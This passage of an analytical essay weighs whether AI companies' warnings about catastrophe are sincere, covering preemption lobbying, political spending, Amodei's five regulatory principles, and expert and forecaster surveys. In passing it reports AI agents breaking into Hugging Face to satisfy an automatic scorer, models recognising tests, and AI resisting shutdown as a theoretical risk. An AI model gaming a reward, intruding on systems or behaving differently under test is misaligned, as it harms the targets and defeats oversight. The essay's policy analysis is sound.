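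In AI policy, the technology industry has most consistently wanted preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

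Companies also argue for a single set of rules because state requirements can be hard to reconcile. At a debate in December, the CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can't easily meet both requirements, and a small one may leave the state instead.

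But preemption also lets a company support regulation and end up with less of it. Suppose a developer expects strict state laws to cost it $50 million a year, and Congress proposes a mild federal law that would override them and cost it $5 million a year. A purely selfish developer would say it wants to be regulated, campaign for the federal law, and save $45 million a year if it passed. If the federal law only set a minimum that states could exceed, the developer would save nothing, because it would still have to obey the state laws. People in Washington call the first kind of law a ceiling and the second a floor.

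The industry's allies first tried to block state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium of this kind. Amodei opposed it publicly, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The 2026 proposals offered something in return for overriding state laws. A bipartisan House draft would have overridden them for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, later objected to the length of the override, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators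 were working in September on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws. Whether the bill would better protect the public depends on how often the government used that power.

The House's FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, said she would make that clause a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. Somebody will have to decide which laws are stricter, which could be hard if a state demands faster incident reports than the federal law but less thorough audits.

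OpenAI's position on preemption has changed considerably. In March 2025, when hundreds of state bills were pending, it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they voluntarily gave the federal government access to those models (Insurance Journal, 2025). In February 2026 Lehane was still arguing for one national rulebook and complaining that states acting alone can often only punish companies after the harm has happened (Fox News, *AI raises the stakes for national security*, 2026). By July he was campaigning state by state. Under this strategy, which he calls "reverse federalism," similar laws in several large states become a national standard in practice, and Congress then adopts it.

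Politico describes the state campaign as a backup strategy for when legislation stalls in Washington. That seems right, since OpenAI still wants a single standard but is now pursuing it through the states. But a company that wanted no rules would be unlikely to help pass them in New York and Illinois, although it might well help write them if it thought they were coming anyway.

Companies have also fought state rules about harms unrelated to catastrophe. Musk's xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law that mainly requires companies to give people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version lacks "many important safety and testing requirements". Musk can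 consistently fear a rogue superintelligence and dislike Colorado's law, but his record still fits the suspicion that executives prefer rules about future dangers to rules about present ones.

### Money in the midterms

AI companies and people connected to them also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers of the super PAC Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supported one national framework and opposed what it called a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

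Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity, but I find this the hardest part of the record to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI says it has supported the RAISE Act. In 2023 Brockman co-wrote the post warning of "existential risk", and in November 2026 he joined Altman in proposing limits on how capable AI may become. In between, he helped pay for a campaign against a politician who had passed one of the first American laws on the subject. Perhaps he objected only to states regulating AI instead of Congress, or changed his mind as the models improved. He may also have wanted a national law weaker than New York's.

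Meta set up its own super PACs and had put about $65 million into them by early 2026. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) describes a single super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Zuckerberg, but Meta's groups are separate. Meta's spending was at least consistent with Zuckerberg's stated view that each company already has enough reason to be careful.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. That is a large political donation, but Anthropic now takes in that much in less than three hours. The donation shows that the company wanted safeguards enough to spend money supporting them, but not why, because a company that hoped to burden its competitors would have supported the same candidates.

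The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This changes how we should read what the companies have said since. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could simply oppose it when Congress seemed unlikely to pass a law, but now that a law seems much more likely, the company would do better to propose one it can accept.

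### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his outline for such a law on 30 November, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets it against the coming change of control in Congress. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column in a conservative outlet, summarises the five principles in some detail:

1. Risk assessment. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it inside the company, and not just before selling it. It would report serious incidents publicly and could give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators alone.

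2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, much as large banks have to admit supervisors.

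4. A speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. The regulator could lengthen the wait substantially.

5. Pacing. A qualified agency would set levels of capability and the safeguards that each level requires, and it would block any model that reached a level without them. It would not have to show that the model was about to cause harm. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

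The speed limit is the most unusual of these. A developer would normally start using its best new model to develop the successor immediately. Under Amodei's plan, its researchers would have to keep using the previous model for two or three months, which would give people time to study the new one before it was used in that work. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The law would probably exempt work on alignment and security, and I suspect lawyers would fight over the exemption constantly. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

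All five principles would bind Anthropic. It already does some version of the first three, and it says it has delayed internal use of one of its own models. But a law would prevent it from abandoning these practices, and the power to block a model could cost it billions in sales. The speed limit would at first hurt the company with the best model most, because a company with a weaker model gives up less by leaving it idle. But if every company loses the same two or three months in each generation, the leader stays ahead.

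Hot Air objects that the law would bind only American developers, while Chinese ones release cheap and capable open-weight models nearly every month. If so, Amodei is asking for a law that would put Anthropic at a disadvantage against some of its fastest-growing competitors, which makes it less likely that he is trying to protect his business. Hot Air answers that the plan would also drive non-Western models out of the American market. Excluding them would certainly help Anthropic, but it isn't one of the five principles.

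Mowshowitz approves of most of the plan but doubts it is strong enough. He thinks a determined company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed very little. He also says Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. By his account, even companies that voluntarily support the third principle have found it inconvenient, so a law would need to define access precisely.

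### Preemption, liability and OpenAI's alternative

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, and he thinks states should be free to go further in most areas. He thereby gives up what the industry has lobbied for most persistently, a federal law that overrides state laws. He also opposes protecting companies that comply from lawsuits, which would be another valuable favour to them. He thinks regulation should add to existing liability and compliance should not be a defence, which answers Erick Erickson's complaint about the September essay.

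Amodei's version of liability is still fairly mild. A company would pay for harm only if it had failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it would pay however careful it had been. A company that spends a lot on safety has less to fear from the milder rule than a careless rival does, so Amodei's position is convenient for Anthropic as well as sensible.

In his September essay for OpenAI, Lehane makes many of the same proposals, including mandatory national rules that would apply only to a handful of leading developers.

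| Issue | Amodei, November 2026 | Lehane, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a dangerous model | The government could block training, internal use or release | Shared standards for when development should slow or stop; no agency with a power to block |
| AI that improves AI | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Common ways to measure progress; no full recursive self-improvement until it is safe |
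| State laws | A federal floor, which states may exceed in most areas | States should act until Congress does, and should adopt similar rules |
| Lawsuits | Obeying the law should be no defence | No position |

The largest difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals is whether the government could block a model's deployment. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main body for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* observes that the Center could not stop a company from deploying a model under this plan, whereas the government could under Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later. A law based on OpenAI's proposal would require developers to submit to tests but would let them decide whether to deploy a model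 after a bad result. Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November by calling for shared limits on capability.

The Institute for Security and Technology also found that the blueprint's main requirements depend on things that do not exist yet. Its analysts say the blueprint lists obligations that actually have to be met in sequence, and leaves out some of the steps. Comparable safety reports, for example, would first need agreed measurements. Amodei's plan has the same problem, because an agency can't block models above a certain level of capability until someone has worked out how to measure capability.

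Judging by these documents, Anthropic is asking for stricter rules than OpenAI is, and it would have to follow them itself. That makes its warnings somewhat more credible. But Amodei's essay is an early outline, and companies do much of their lobbying later, over definitions and exemptions. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, is weaker on evaluators than the essay.

### Capture by weak rules

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean that the companies want strict rules to keep competitors out. A company can also capture policy by weakening rules or preventing them altogether. Its preference depends on whether a rule would cost it more than it would cost its rivals. Most laws contain clauses of both kinds, so a company may sincerely support a bill while lobbying to remove one of its clauses.

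Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that both results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Anthropic lobbied for SB 53 and got it, but this was capture only if SB 53 is bad for the public. So we can't tell whether a safety law is an example of capture without some idea of how dangerous AI is, a question people often hope to avoid by alleging capture.

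The researchers carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions politicians consider. Experts in 13 named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and experts in 10 named influence through academics. Companies can set the agenda by warning about catastrophe, but the experts' examples were mostly of companies arguing against regulation. Lobbyists often said, for instance, that rules would help China win an arms race.

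Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said that barriers to entry are irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most of the experts also thought American AI policy had not yet been captured.

These are informed opinions from people who watched the lobbying closely, but the researchers interviewed only a few of them and did not choose them at random. They could describe what companies asked for but could only guess at the reasons. Some thought that companies might support rules out of real concern for public safety, and others thought it was to embarrass a competitor. The interviews also took place more than two years before Anthropic proposed letting the government block its models, so the experts had much less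 pro-regulation lobbying to explain.

Birhane and colleagues studied news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include lobbying, jobs for former officials, bribery, sponsored research and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing much. Researchers had collected 25 articles themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

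They found 249 instances. The most common kinds of behaviour included disregarding laws on matters such as copyright and privacy, and interpreting those laws in self-serving ways. In 49 of the articles, someone offered a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected themselves but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Labelling the articles also took some judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these mechanisms changed a law.

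Their method also can't show much about motive, because it counts any communication meant to influence officials as a mechanism of capture, whatever the company is asking for. An Anthropic lobbyist who wants stricter audits and a Meta lobbyist who wants none could receive the same label. The main justifications on the list are all arguments against regulation, so a company that used frightening warnings to get strict rules passed would be hard to recognise in this scheme, except perhaps as ethics washing or hype.

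Documents a company never expected to become public would be better evidence of what it wants. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Time compared OpenAI's public and private positions using papers it obtained from the European Commission. If Democrats in Congress use their new power to subpoena the companies' correspondence about SB 1047 and preemption, we may be able to do the same for the others.

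## Do people with nothing to sell say the same?

Until more of those papers become public, we can compare the companies' warnings with the opinions of people who don't sell AI, though hardly any of these people are completely disinterested. Many of them think a catastrophe is possible, but most give it lower odds than Amodei does, and some well-informed ones think the fear is misplaced.

### What AI researchers think

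The best-known survey is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. One random group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 10–25%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists individual estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%.

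A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. Taken literally, this is inconsistent with the first group's 5%, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all of them combined. The researchers evidently had no precise figure in mind. It seems safer to read 5% as "unlikely, but far from negligible". That figure also includes futures in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them.

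Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. That is a good reply, since people who have barely considered superhuman AI are unlikely to have joined a survey to warn about it. Even if every researcher who didn't take part saw no danger, about one in twelve of those invited would still have given extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

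The respondents made at least one poor forecast. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI has already solved several such problems.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Grace. In the summer of 2024, only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Another 4% named alignment and control, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation. The 4,260 responses analysed came from about 4% of the people invited, so self-selection by sceptics and enthusiasts could have skewed the results even more than in Grace's survey.

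Both results can be right, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Most respondents to both surveys were also optimistic: in Grace's, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and in O'Donovan's, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

Both surveys are now old for this field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer one, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% preferred faster progress. These were separate surveys, so the difference is only a rough guide to how far opinion has moved.

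A smaller survey suggests that researchers disagree partly because some know little about AI safety research. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 people, 10% of those he emailed. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought people generally overstate those risks. The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Field concludes that better explanations might help. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, and he recruited most of his safety researchers from a fellowship programme in the subject.

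### What forecasters think

Predicting rare events is a separate skill that experts on a technology may lack. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%.

Superforecasters' better records are a reason to trust their lower figure, but their record on AI is weaker. In the same study, they gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts in the various risks gave about 9%. AI reached it in July 2025. That one success doesn't prove the experts right about extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that the forecasters most concerned about AI also gave higher odds to catastrophes that have little to do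 with it, and suggests that pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent forecasts, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey covered a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
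| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

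In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. Agents already finish several days' research by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with that scenario, so the figure for rapid progress probably deserves more weight.

The panel also considered smaller disasters, which are closer to what Amodei described in September. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70%. Both groups thought that, if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% for the experts. The botnet Amodei described would qualify, and he said it might be possible within a year. Both groups took this kind of danger seriously but seemed to expect it later, although they answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

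In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. But "catastrophic" could mean $100 billion of damage or a collapse of privacy, so we can infer very little from this about the risk of extinction.

### Scientists outside the companies

The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on it under Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The report also warned that models increasingly distinguished tests from real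 use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

That is a less alarming view than Amodei's, although it predates the summer's attacks. In October, METR similarly judged Anthropic's current risk to be low, mainly because the company's models were still limited.

Bengio's own views are more pessimistic than the report he chaired. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His main concern is agency, because a system that pursues goals in the world can do things that a purely question-answering system can't. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said that nobody knows how to estimate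 it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He argues that people have no experience of controlling anything more intelligent than themselves, and that more control will help an AI pursue almost any goal.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01%. He thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well enough to become superintelligent. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

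Many intelligent people have no desire to dominate, as LeCun says, but that doesn't answer Hinton. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any such desire, because they were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer. LeCun's argument about language models has also become harder to defend as the models have improved. He has interests of his own, since he worked for Meta until late 2025 and then started a company that is betting on a different kind of AI.

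Emily Bender makes a more basic objection. In 2021 she and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. She therefore sees talk of a machine taking over as a fantasy that helps the companies. She may be right about understanding, which is partly a philosophical question, but a program can break into a computer without understanding it.

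The best sceptical case comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments adopt new tools slowly. They distinguish an AI's intelligence from its power, and argue that people can limit its power with ordinary precautions such as restricted permissions, monitoring and better computer security, even if nobody solves alignment. Elsewhere they argue that estimates like 5% or 10% are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events or accepted theory to base them on.

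July's attack partly supports both sides. Misaligned agents were able to cause harm because ordinary precautions had failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that better precautions would have stopped them. But their argument depends on companies taking those precautions reliably, and one of the best-funded AI companies in the world did not. They are probably right that the risk can't be reliably estimated as a percentage, and Hinton half agrees, but if so, we can't know that the risk is small.

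People on both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. Bengio founded a nonprofit research group, LawZero, in 2025, and Narayanan, Kapoor and Bender have all written sceptical books about AI. These stakes are tiny compared with Anthropic's, and none seems large enough to explain what these people believe.

### Insiders who spoke out

Jacob Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). We have only his word for what executives say in private, but if he is right, their public warnings are milder than what they believe, which is the opposite of what we would expect from marketing.

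His criticism was narrower than many people assumed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of a race, not fake. He was leaving the industry altogether, but he also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Giving up those shares is good evidence that he was sincere. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which a slowdown might make less valuable.

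Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to come up with one. This was awkward for a senior employee to admit, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public as the careful AI company. His reply also implied that the world needs more of the work he does. But he held similar views before Anthropic existed, when he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for its pessimism about AI.

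Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, as saying that the company's more senior employees are more concerned. This could mean that people worry more as they learn more. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference among AI researchers in general. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and hired people who agreed with them.

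Earlier insiders paid very different prices for speaking out.

| Person | What they gave up or risked | What they kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | His job at Google, at the age of 75 | Freedom to criticise the industry |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | His job leading alignment work at OpenAI | A similar job at Anthropic within weeks |
| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | His post as OpenAI's chief scientist | His own AI company, worth $32 billion within a year |
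| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth | The shares, after OpenAI backed down |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Anthropic shares that he would have started to own in two months | His OpenAI shares |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Possibly his standing with his employer | His job |

Kokotajlo's case is the clearest. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. He refused. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous channels for reporting dangers, and not punish people who went public after those channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. We learn very little from most former employees' silence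 when contracts can forbid them to speak. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers this October, for reasons the two sides dispute, may also make current staff more cautious.

Employees who signed the staff letter of July 2026 risked much less. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools that would let developers deliberately slow down. Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so the others probably had little reason to fear for their jobs.

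The columnist Erick Erickson suspects that Coxon's resignation was part of a campaign. In Townhall, he notes that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and that the first three accounts to promote the post belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon also received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor.

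These claims come from a column that Claude mostly wrote, and at least one detail is wrong. Erickson says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round, but Tallinn led it. Even if the rest is accurate, it mainly shows that Coxon planned his publicity, as people who want an audience usually do. His campaign also accuses Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, which would be odd if it were meant to benefit the company. The scholarship suggests that Coxon knew the arguments about AI risk before he worked at either company, so he may already have had his fears when he joined.

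### Before there was anything to sell

Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also called for governments to regulate the technology. He and others founded OpenAI ten months later, and it had no commercial product until 2020, so he can't have invented these views to sell ChatGPT.

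Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made old emails public, so we can also see some of what Altman said in private. In May 2015 he told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 Sutskever wrote to both men that OpenAI's purpose included avoiding a dictatorship by whoever controlled the most powerful AI.

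These messages are better evidence than a press release, but Altman had a motive here too. Musk had been publicly calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat since 2014, and Altman wanted his money and support for a new laboratory. Talking about the danger was a good way to get them. Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017 are useful because he wasn't trying to persuade anybody. In them he worried about who should control OpenAI and also asked what would get him to a billion dollars, so people can evidently want to save the world and get rich from the same project.

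Amodei's early record is more technical. In June 2016, when he worked at Google, he and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes how a badly designed goal could lead to accidents. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might just close its eyes. This is called reward hacking, and OpenAI's agents did the same on a much larger scale ten years later.

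The paper is good evidence that Amodei cared about alignment long before he could profit from it, and that he was right about one of the ways alignment fails. It doesn't show that he expected a catastrophe, because he and his co-authors deliberately set extreme scenarios aside. Co-author Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

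### People who profit from calm

Like Jensen Huang, investors and companies that give their models away have a financial reason to call AI safe.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in many AI companies, argued in 2023 that fear of AI killing people is a "category error", because AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything. ABC News reports that David Sacks, also a venture capitalist, attributes calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Arthur Mensch, who runs the French open-weight developer Mistral, has compared talk of artificial general intelligence to a belief in God. Strict rules on powerful models could cost all three men money, and might cost an open-weight developer the most.

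Andreessen's and Sacks's reassurances deserve as much skepticism as the companies' warnings, but their arguments still need an answer. Andreessen's argument that AI isn't alive is weak, because a computer virus isn't alive either and can still shut down a hospital. Sacks makes a stronger point when he asks who pays the people warning about AI.

AI researchers also have a reason to play down the risk, since their jobs and grants depend on AI research continuing. A 5% estimate from them is therefore somewhat more persuasive than the same figure from a nonprofit that exists to reduce the risk.

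### How many independent opinions are there?

Self-selection can greatly change a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a question adapted from Grace's before hearing the speakers, gave a median estimate of around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. Small changes in the question and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event on existential risk are plainly not typical. People who make a career of studying it must also be atypical, though less so.

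Many of the people who warn about AI also share funders. Moskovitz largely finances Open Philanthropy, which paid for Grace's survey along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn both helped fund Bengio's LawZero. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Sacks says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

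Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The median was also 5% in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. METR's October review harshly criticized Anthropic's own account of its safety, which would be unlikely if METR were trying to serve Anthropic's investors. Tallinn and Moskovitz seem more likely to fund people who already agree with them than to buy anyone's opinion. But this still makes the agreement weaker evidence, because researchers who disagree may struggle to get funding.

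Finally, people get their information from the same places. Much of the International AI Safety Report's evidence on whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon comes from the developers' own tests. People also copy one another. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views, while Jan Leike's very similar one in 2024 got 6.1 million. He describes an "information cascade", in which people stop relying on their own judgement because so many others seem to agree. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his warning.

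Even slightly correlated errors make a large group's estimate much less informative than it looks. If *n* people estimate a risk and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. For 1,300 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten independent estimates.

A single endorsement is also weaker evidence if it might be copied. In the earlier example, a reliable outsider who agreed with the company raised our estimate of the danger from 41% to about 76%. If there is an even chance that the outsider is just repeating the company, the estimate rises only to about 53%.

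The respondents to Grace's survey who said they had hardly thought about superhuman AI are the least likely to be repeating someone else's view. Their median was also 5%, but they knew the least about the question.

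## Why do companies race to build what they call dangerous?

Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 10–25%, yet he left one AI company and helped to found another. People inside the industry worry about this too. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who has been invited to speak to current employees since he quit OpenAI, on what they ask themselves: "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

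The executives' defence has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does.
2. The world is safer if a careful company is among those at the frontier.
3. A company can make this difference only while its models are competitive.
4. The benefits are too large to give up.

### Somebody will build it anyway

Altman relied on the first premise in May 2015, when he suggested to Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. By July 2023 Musk had his own company, xAI, and Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that Musk and Altman were racing to build a superintelligence because both thought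 AI could wipe out humanity. Amodei applies the argument to countries, writing that if careful developers abstained, authoritarian powers might end up controlling AI.

The premise that somebody will build powerful AI anyway is probably true in the long run, because several companies have the money and skill to continue if any one competitor stopped. But it leaves the timing open. Amodei argues for pacing because he thinks an extra year or two matters a great deal. By that reasoning, a company that brings critical levels of capability a year closer does serious harm, even if another would have reached them eventually.

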